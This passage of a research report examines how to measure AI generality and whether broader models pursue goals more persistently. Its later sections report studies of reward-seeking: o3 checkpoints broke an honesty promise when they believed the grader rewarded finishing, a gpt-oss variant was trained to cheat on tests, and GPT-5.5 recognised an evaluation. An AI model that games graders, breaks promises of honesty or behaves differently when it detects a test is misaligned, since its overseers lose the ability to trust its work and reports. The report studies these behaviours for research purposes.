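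The car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four but is less general than ChatGPT-3.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools outranks ChatGPT-3.5 on everything except generality. Keeping the ratings separate prevents an evaluator from mistaking new tools, or permission to act alone, for greater breadth.

These ratings are judgements about each system and do not come from a common set of tests. The levels are also too coarse to separate the two chat models, and a system's level still depends on the pass mark. The all-rounder belongs at G.5 if a score of 0.5 counts as success and the ten domains cover all human cognitive tasks, but at G.0 if 0.5 counts as failure.

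### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a much finer scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's overview, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of models that took more than one. In simplified form, it assumes that

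$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has D = 145 and a = 0.2, a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 27 per cent and one with an ECI of 150 about 73 per cent. This method can compare a model tested only on old benchmarks with one tested only on new ones, as long as other models were tested on some of each.

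Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and Epoch AI treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ.

The index is useful for comparing models over several years, but it doesn't directly measure breadth. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own domain. A model with an uneven profile can also get a high ECI, because strong results on some benchmarks can compensate for weak ones on others. Separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity show some of this unevenness. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics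 than its overall level would suggest.

Equal indices in every domain would show only that a language model has the usual pattern of strengths. If all language models are poor at reading maps, the statistical model treats map-reading benchmarks as difficult, so a language model that performs as badly on them as its general level predicts does not look uneven.

### The general factor

A single index can summarise so many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across 17 benchmarks, although its notes on the analysis give the number as 15. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

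Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores more than a century ago. They use factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations between scores. If one quantity accounts for most of the variation, they call it the general factor, or *g*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to 156 language models and ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large dimension, as well as a much smaller one that favours agentic tasks and is of borderline significance.

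*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A hypothetical example with three models shows why the distinction matters.

| Model | Programming | Reading maps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The two scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models, yet none of the models can read a map competently. A general factor describes how a population varies. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a population with a strong general factor may still contain a few very specialised members.

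Haznitrama and colleagues found gaps of this kind. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. In the harder version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw only images and 0.99 when it also had a text description. Eleven people who could see their earlier moves averaged 0.98 across all versions of the test. The models' scores on a visual pattern test had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. This part of the study covered only ten models, all from 2025, so the correlation is imprecise and newer models may have closed some of the gaps.

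### Effects of date, size and selection

The strength of the general factor also depends on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI cautions that models released far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Suppose three models from 2019 and three from 2025 take two tests, with these results:

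| Model | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, first | 6 | 4 |
| 2019, second | 5 | 5 |
| 2019, third | 4 | 6 |
| 2025, first | 3 | 1 |
| 2025, second | 2 | 2 |
| 2025, third | 1 | 3 |

Within each year, the tests rank the models in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all six models it is 0.54, because every 2025 model beats every 2019 model on both tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether abilities are correlated in current models should therefore compare models released within a few months of each other.

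Model size can have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed open models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between the groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size accounts for only part of the agreement.

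Kearns also found that a conventional factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. A new statistical model gave two large factors instead, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. This model allowed size to influence abilities, and it also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and scores with an S-shaped one. A version with the S-shaped relationship but without size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so the shape of the curve seems to have divided the factor. The number of factors an analysis finds may therefore depend on such statistical choices as much as on the language models tested.

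Other studies also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to develop one for people.

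Developers can also change the population of AI systems much faster than human populations change. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that adding many copies of one unusual system could make the other systems look like the exceptions. Their measure avoids this problem as long as it derives difficulty from the task itself rather than from how many systems solve it.

### What benchmarks measure

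Benchmarks with different names can test the same narrow range of abilities. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) examined the construct validity of 20 benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they claim to measure. They rated how much each question demanded of various abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more.

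They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability it is meant to measure if its questions demand at least level 2 of that ability on average and vary enough in difficulty (a standard deviation of at least 1). They counted it as specific if its average demand for every other ability is below level 2. No benchmark did well on both criteria. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but it mostly tested whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about time, but it was sensitive only to everyday knowledge.

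The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones would change some verdicts. But the problem affects any count of domains. If a medical benchmark and a legal one both depend mainly on finding details in long documents, a model that passes both has shown the same ability twice. A model may also fail a mathematics benchmark because the questions require knowledge of chemistry, and an evaluator could then record two weaknesses when there is only one.

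### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses these ratings to measure models as well as benchmarks. It has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. The puzzle might be rated level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

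The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a rubric for each scale, with examples for every level.
2. Have a language model rate each question on every scale. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.
3. Give the questions to the model under test. For each level of a scale, calculate its success rate on questions at that level whose other demands are no higher.
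4. Fit a curve to these success rates. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has an even chance of success.

Limiting the other demands in step 3 makes it less likely that a failure on a reasoning question comes from missing knowledge. Testing another model doesn't change the resulting profile of 18 abilities, but a model's ECI can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models' results.

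A profile can also explain seemingly contradictory results. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized reasoning model, correctly answered 90.5 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K but only 13.3 per cent of the questions in the hard version of OlymMATH. Its quantitative reasoning was at level 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while a typical hard OlymMATH question requires about level 4 or 5 on some scales. Both results fit the model's measured level, so an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether it can do mathematics in general.

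Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and used the demand ratings to predict which questions each would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was about 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports an accuracy of about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be the paper's score of 0.882 for GPT-4o on the same measure, which is not the share of predictions that were right.

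### From an ability profile to a breadth score

ADeLe produces a profile of abilities rather than a single number for breadth, so an evaluator has to decide how to summarise it. Suppose there were only four scales, and one model had abilities of 5, 5, 1 and 1 while another had 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3. The first can usually solve a task that demands 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the second usually can't. For a task that demands level 2 on all four scales, the reverse is true. Since most practical tasks combine several abilities, one weak ability can cause failures in many domains. Reporting a model's lowest abilities alongside its average would therefore describe its breadth better than the average alone.

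This comparison assumes that level 3 on one scale is equivalent to level 3 on another. Zhou and colleagues aimed for this with a rule of thumb that each extra level cuts the share of people who can solve a question to about a tenth, but they have not calibrated the scales precisely. The current version also covers only text and leaves out abilities such as navigation. It has few good questions at level 5 or above, so the strongest current models may reach the top of several scales, which would make their profiles look more even than they are.

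To compare breadth with goal-directedness, the evaluator also needs breadth tests that require little persistence. If each domain's task took ten hours, an agent that gave up after one hour would fail them all and look narrow, whatever its abilities. ADeLe's questions largely avoid this problem because they have short answers that another model can check automatically. It also helps that ADeLe rates the amount of material on its own scale, since ten easy sums in one question are harder to get completely right than one sum but require no more mathematical ability. The evaluator could then score breadth on a broad set of short tasks and persistence on separate long ones.

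## Testing whether breadth predicts goal pursuit

Once every model has scores for both breadth and goal pursuit, an evaluator can check whether the two rise together. Nobody appears to have run this comparison in full. Most of the evidence concerns success on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can complete multi-step tasks by acting. The rest concerns habits, preferences or goals that a model may carry from one task to another.

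### A fair comparison between models

As explained earlier, the scores for breadth and goal pursuit have to come from different tasks. An evaluator could measure breadth with short questions in many domains, and goal pursuit with capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) or goal drift on long tasks.

Every model should also run in the same harness and with the same effort. Companies define their effort settings differently, so "high" may allow far more reasoning in one model than in another. An evaluator could give each model the same token budget, or test each one at several budgets and compare how the models' scores change with budget.

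Models also differ in ways that an evaluator can't change, including their average ability, their release date and how much their developers trained them to act as agents. A regression can adjust for these differences:

$$G_i = b_0 + b_1 B_i + b_2 C_i + b_3 T_i + b_4 A_i + e_i$$

For each model i, G is goal pursuit, B is breadth, C is average ability, T is release date, A is the amount of agent training, and e is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest is b₁, the difference in goal pursuit associated with a one-unit difference in breadth between models with the same average ability, release date, and amount of agent training.

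Such adjustments can change the result completely. Suppose breadth and goal pursuit have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with release date. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of date is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}} = \frac{0.01}{0.51} \approx 0.02$$

Almost all of the apparent link would come from newer models being better at both.

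Adjusting for average ability is harder, because a single general factor accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. If breadth had a correlation of 0.95 with average ability, only about 10 per cent of the variation in breadth would remain after the adjustment. To have enough variation to study, the evaluator would need some models with deliberately uneven abilities, such as specialists in mathematics or code.

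### The number of models

Everitt and colleagues measured GD in eight models, which is far too few for this purpose. The usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation r across n models is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The table shows how wide this interval is when the observed correlation is 0.3.

| Number of models | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.51 to 0.83 |
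| 14 | −0.27 to 0.72 |
| 30 | −0.07 to 0.60 |
| 80 | 0.09 to 0.49 |

With eight models, the result is compatible with a strong positive correlation, no correlation or a moderately strong negative one. Each adjustment widens the interval about as much as removing one model, so eight models with three adjustments would give an interval from −0.79 to 0.93. An evaluator needs about 85 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

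Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula treats every model as independent. Models from one company share data, methods and priorities, and a company may release several versions of the same model within a year. Twenty models from four companies could provide little more information than four independent ones.

Noisy scores make a real correlation look weaker. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, and real differences between models account for 90 per cent of the variation in breadth scores but only 50 per cent of the variation in goal-pursuit scores. The expected correlation between the scores is then 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.40. Repeating the long tasks would reduce the noise, but it would not make the models more independent.

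### General ability and agentic success

Far more models have scores on agentic benchmarks than on tests of goal pursuit, so it is easier to test whether general ability predicts success as an agent. Epoch AI looked for the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that explain the most variation between models. The leading combination explained about half the variation and gave positive, fairly even weights to very different tests, including 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair software, and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Models that scored well on one of these tests therefore tended to score well on the other.

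The next combination was much smaller and only borderline significant. It separated agentic tests from tests of vision and advanced mathematics.

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (operating a computer) | 0.37 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | −0.26 |
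| VPCT (visual physics) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME (understanding video) | −0.35 |

The five models that scored highest on this combination were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that this reflects Anthropic's priorities. It also describes two possible explanations for the large general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The pattern in Claude's scores is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

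If the link between breadth and goal pursuit is contingent, broad models might keep pursuing their goals only because the companies that can afford to work on many abilities also work on persistence. A smaller company could then build a broad model that abandons its tasks, or a narrow one that keeps working on them.

Two features of the analysis limit what it can show about individual models. For models with several reasoning settings, it used the highest score on each benchmark, so it did not hold reasoning effort constant. It also filled in missing scores using scores from similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

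In 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The new model predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. The benchmarks that best define its agentic dimension, such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, require long sequences of work. This seems to be good evidence that agentic ability is partly separate from the other three.

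However, the four dimensions depend on assumptions that the researchers added. The average test-taker had only about six scores, and 94 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had no score. Without these assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of dimensions. The researchers required human experts to be at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and treated it as likely that each new release in a model family would improve on the last. All ten runs then produced the same dimensions, but four placed the human groups much lower on the agentic dimension than the other six did.

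Assuming that each release improves on the last is a particular problem for a study of breadth, because it nudges the estimate of every ability upwards. A newer model with few scores will look better at both science and agentic work partly because the analysis assumed it would, so a correlation between the two abilities will partly reflect that assumption.

### Weak totals and informative questions

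Two studies seem to disagree about whether ordinary tests can predict agentic success. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that these tests predict it poorly. They compared base models' scores on general knowledge, coding and school mathematics, before any training as assistants, with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The correlations were weak for all three subjects. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on general knowledge, but their software repair scores differed by 30 points.

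Qin and colleagues then turned records of successful agent runs into questions that a base model could answer. For example, the model might see the first few steps of a repair and have to choose the best plan for the next one. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with SWE-bench Verified scores. The two analyses are not fully comparable, because the second left out models from the first that had no public base version.

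Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) were much more successful with ordinary questions in *PACE*. They chose 100 questions to predict scores on each of four agentic benchmarks, drawing on nearly 60,000 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. They favoured questions on which models that ranked higher as agents also did better, then fitted a formula to turn the answers into a predicted score. To test this method, they left out each of their 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

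| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with web browsing) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs involving images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The two results are compatible because a test's total score can obscure performance on the questions that matter. In this invented example, four models take a test with 90 questions about facts and 10 about planning.

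| Model | Facts right | Planning right | Total | Agentic success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 2 | 87 | 20% |
| B | 83 | 4 | 87 | 30% |
| C | 80 | 7 | 87 | 45% |
| D | 78 | 9 | 87 | 50% |

The total score doesn't predict which model is the best agent, but scores on the ten planning questions rank all four models correctly. Qin and colleagues used total scores and Song and colleagues used selected questions, so both groups' findings could be right about the same models.

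The studies also sampled models differently. Qin and colleagues compared base models with agents later trained from them in different ways, whereas Song and colleagues gave both types of test to finished models and ran all the agents in one harness. The studies also disagree less than their averages suggest. Song and colleagues ranked models least accurately on SWE-bench Verified, the only agentic benchmark the two studies share. Their rank correlation of 0.67 fell to 0.39 when they left out a step that allowed for noise in the agentic scores.

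Questions can predict agentic success without resembling agentic work. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected to predict performance on it tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that most of their models could already handle the coding questions, so the visual ones better distinguished strong models from weaker ones. They recommend updating the set of models regularly, and such questions may stop predicting success when a company trains a model differently.

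These predictions are not evidence about breadth, because the method selects and weights questions to suit a particular target. To test breadth, an evaluator would have to fix a breadth score beforehand, such as a model's weakest abilities on a broad set of scales, and check whether adding it improves a prediction based on average ability.

Even if broader models had more agentic success, this could reflect greater ability rather than stronger goal pursuit. Suppose a narrow, a medium and a broad model could complete 40, 60 and 80 per cent of a set of tasks if they fully applied themselves, and that random actions complete none. If their GD scores were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they would complete 36, 48 and 56 per cent. Success would rise with breadth even though the broader models pursued the goal less strongly.

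### Planning habits in 80 models

The largest study of how agents behave across tasks, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), covers 80 models, enough to detect a moderate correlation. The researchers collected 345,667 public records of agent runs and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. They used a language model to label what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or carrying out a command, and counted the kinds of words each agent used.

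Some models had run mostly on certain tasks or in certain harnesses, so the researchers separated these influences statistically:

$$y = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e$$

Here y is a feature of one run, such as the share of its behaviour that consists of planning. μ is a baseline, α and β are the effects of the task and the harness, γ is the effect of the model, and e is the remaining variation. Subtracting α and β leaves a value that is easier to compare between models. Without γ, the estimated effect of a harness that one model used heavily would include the effect of that model's habits.

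Of 318 features, 79 were stable within a task, were fairly consistent across tasks and differed enough between models. One of these was the share of planning, and models' scores for it on different kinds of task had an average correlation of 0.52. Any comparison between models assumes that at least some tendencies belong to the model and carry over to new tasks, and these results support that assumption.

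The 79 features formed six groups, one of which Zhao and colleagues call planfulness. A planful model writes out what it will do next at almost every step, and returns to planning after evaluating a result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1, o3 and o4-mini were the least. Planfulness correlated with release date at 0.42 and with success at 0.38. With 80 models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation with success runs from about 0.17 to 0.55.

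The researchers conclude that planfulness directly aids success, but the correlation can't establish that, because both could have risen as developers improved their models. If success correlated at 0.6 with release date, for example, adjusting for date would reduce the correlation between planfulness and success from 0.38 to about 0.18, and its interval would include zero. The success figures are also raw averages, not adjusted for task and harness as the traits were, so a model run on easy tasks would look more successful.

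Planfulness is also a poor measure of goal pursuit. An agent can announce a new plan at every step while pursuing a different goal each time. GPT-5.1, the least planful of the 80 models, was the only model in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation that kept or returned to its assigned goal in every takeover. According to Zhao and colleagues, models with low planfulness either carry out commands without stating a plan or plan once at the start and then work through long batches. Some may also plan in reasoning that their developers don't publish, so those plans wouldn't appear in the records.

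The labels are uncertain. A person and the language model both labelled the same 56 steps from eight runs, and the person found planning in 11 steps while the model found it in 22. Their agreement was only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Consistent mislabelling could still produce a stable trait, but that trait might not be planning.

The same records could provide a better measure. An evaluator could find runs where a command failed or irrelevant material appeared, and label whether the agent returned to the assigned task in its next few steps. Averaging these labels over many tasks, with the same adjustments, would give each model a persistence score. The evaluator could then compare that score with breadth, which the study did not measure.

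### Consistent preferences in larger models

Another possible sign of goals is a consistent set of preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and looked for a utility function that would account for the answers. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. The researchers took this as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow.

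Critics have questioned whether the answers reveal stable values, because a forced choice between two outcomes doesn't let a model express indifference, and small changes to the question can change the answer. The second concern applies to questionnaires generally. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models' answers shift with the wording of a prompt and the order of the options.

Greater ability could also make preferences look more coherent without changing them. Suppose two models rank three outcomes in the same order, and each model compares the outcomes in pairs, independently picking the one it prefers with probability p. The chance that a model's three choices form a circle is p(1 − p), which is 21 per cent for a weak model with p = 0.7 and about 5 per cent for a stronger one with p = 0.95.

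Models' self-descriptions can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. Zhao and colleagues compared their planfulness scores with the models' questionnaire scores for conscientiousness, the closest human trait, and found a correlation of 0.12, which was not statistically significant. To test whether stated preferences guide behaviour, an evaluator could let an agent bring about one of two outcomes during an unrelated task and check whether it gives up time or reward for its stated preference. Hägele and colleagues found that errors do not consistently become more coherent as models get larger, which is another reason not to treat coherent answers as evidence of coherent action.

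### Reward-seeking and varied training

Comparing finished models can't show whether becoming broader gives a model goals. Training on many kinds of task could instill one goal that is useful in all of them, and the most obvious candidate is reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

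A reward-seeking model behaves like one that pursues the user's goal whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If the copies then behave differently, the model's beliefs about the grader influence what it does. This resembles the test that Kenton and colleagues use to define an agent, but it changes the model's beliefs about the consequences of its actions instead of the consequences themselves.

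Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one example, the user's and the grader's preferences conflicted, and GPT-5.5 identified the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that improved its abilities and included no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

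| Checkpoint | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. The average of 14 coding evaluations showed a smaller increase. In those evaluations, the documents described harmless preferences, such as one type of quotation mark over another. When the documents described conflicting preferences for two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the increase was specific to graders. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that gave both authorities equal weight would show no difference between them however well it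 had learned the documents.

In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. Training in one kind of cheating was therefore associated with a much more general sensitivity to graders.

These results are the best evidence so far that training can produce a goal that a model pursues across tasks, but they don't show that breadth produced it. The later o3 checkpoints had received more training, and nobody varied the range of tasks while keeping the amount of training constant. The strength of the trend also differed between evaluations, and the researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation.

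The effect may also not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find it. This was one person's project during a training course, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways. The result is therefore better evidence that the effect depends on the model or its training than that the original finding was wrong.

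Predicting when reward-seeking will appear requires a theory of how traits spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

A simplified calculation shows how varied training could favour reward-seeking, even if the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose a model thinks about what the grader wants in a share p of its attempts and relies on skills specific to the task in the rest:

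$$\text{average reward} = p\,R_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{local}}$$

R<sub>seek</sub> and R<sub>local</sub> are the average rewards from the two approaches. Training tends to increase p for as long as R<sub>seek</sub> is higher. Suppose R<sub>seek</sub> starts at 0.6 and R<sub>local</sub> at 0.4, p is 1 per cent, and the run consists of 10,000 attempts. If all the attempts are at one task, the model gets plenty of practice at it, so R<sub>local</sub> may pass 0.6 before p has grown much. If the attempts cover 100 unrelated tasks, each task gets only 100, so the skills specific to it improve slowly. But thinking about the grader may help with every task, so all 10,000 attempts can reinforce it.

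Varied training would favor reward-seeking only if reward-seeking had an advantage to begin with and carried over between tasks better than other skills do. Knowing what a grader rewards may not help a model much if it can't do the task. Many harmless skills, such as arithmetic and careful reading, are also useful in many environments, and so is keeping to the user's goal. Varied training could therefore strengthen the pursuit of assigned goals instead, especially if the graders are hard to fool.

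What training rewards probably matters as much as how varied the training is. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The resulting improvements extended to domains outside the training and persisted under adversarial pressure. This shows that tendencies other than reward-seeking can also carry over to new tasks.

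A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. An evaluator could take one base language model and train some copies on a single kind of task, some on ten and some on 100, with the same total number of attempts, the same harness and several copies in each group. This would remove the differences in date, developer and agent training that make commercial models hard to compare. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that large designs are feasible, at least for reinforcement learning agents in general. They compared over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 environments unlike those in training.

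The evaluator would then measure the copies' breadth on short questions, their GD and goal drift on unfamiliar long tasks, and how much their behavior depends on their beliefs about the grader. If the copies with varied training had higher GD and drifted less, varied training would have strengthened their pursuit of assigned goals. If they kept to the assigned goal only when they believed the grader rewarded it, they would have acquired a different goal. If they became broader but their other scores didn't change, that would be good evidence that developers can increase breadth without increasing goal pursuit.
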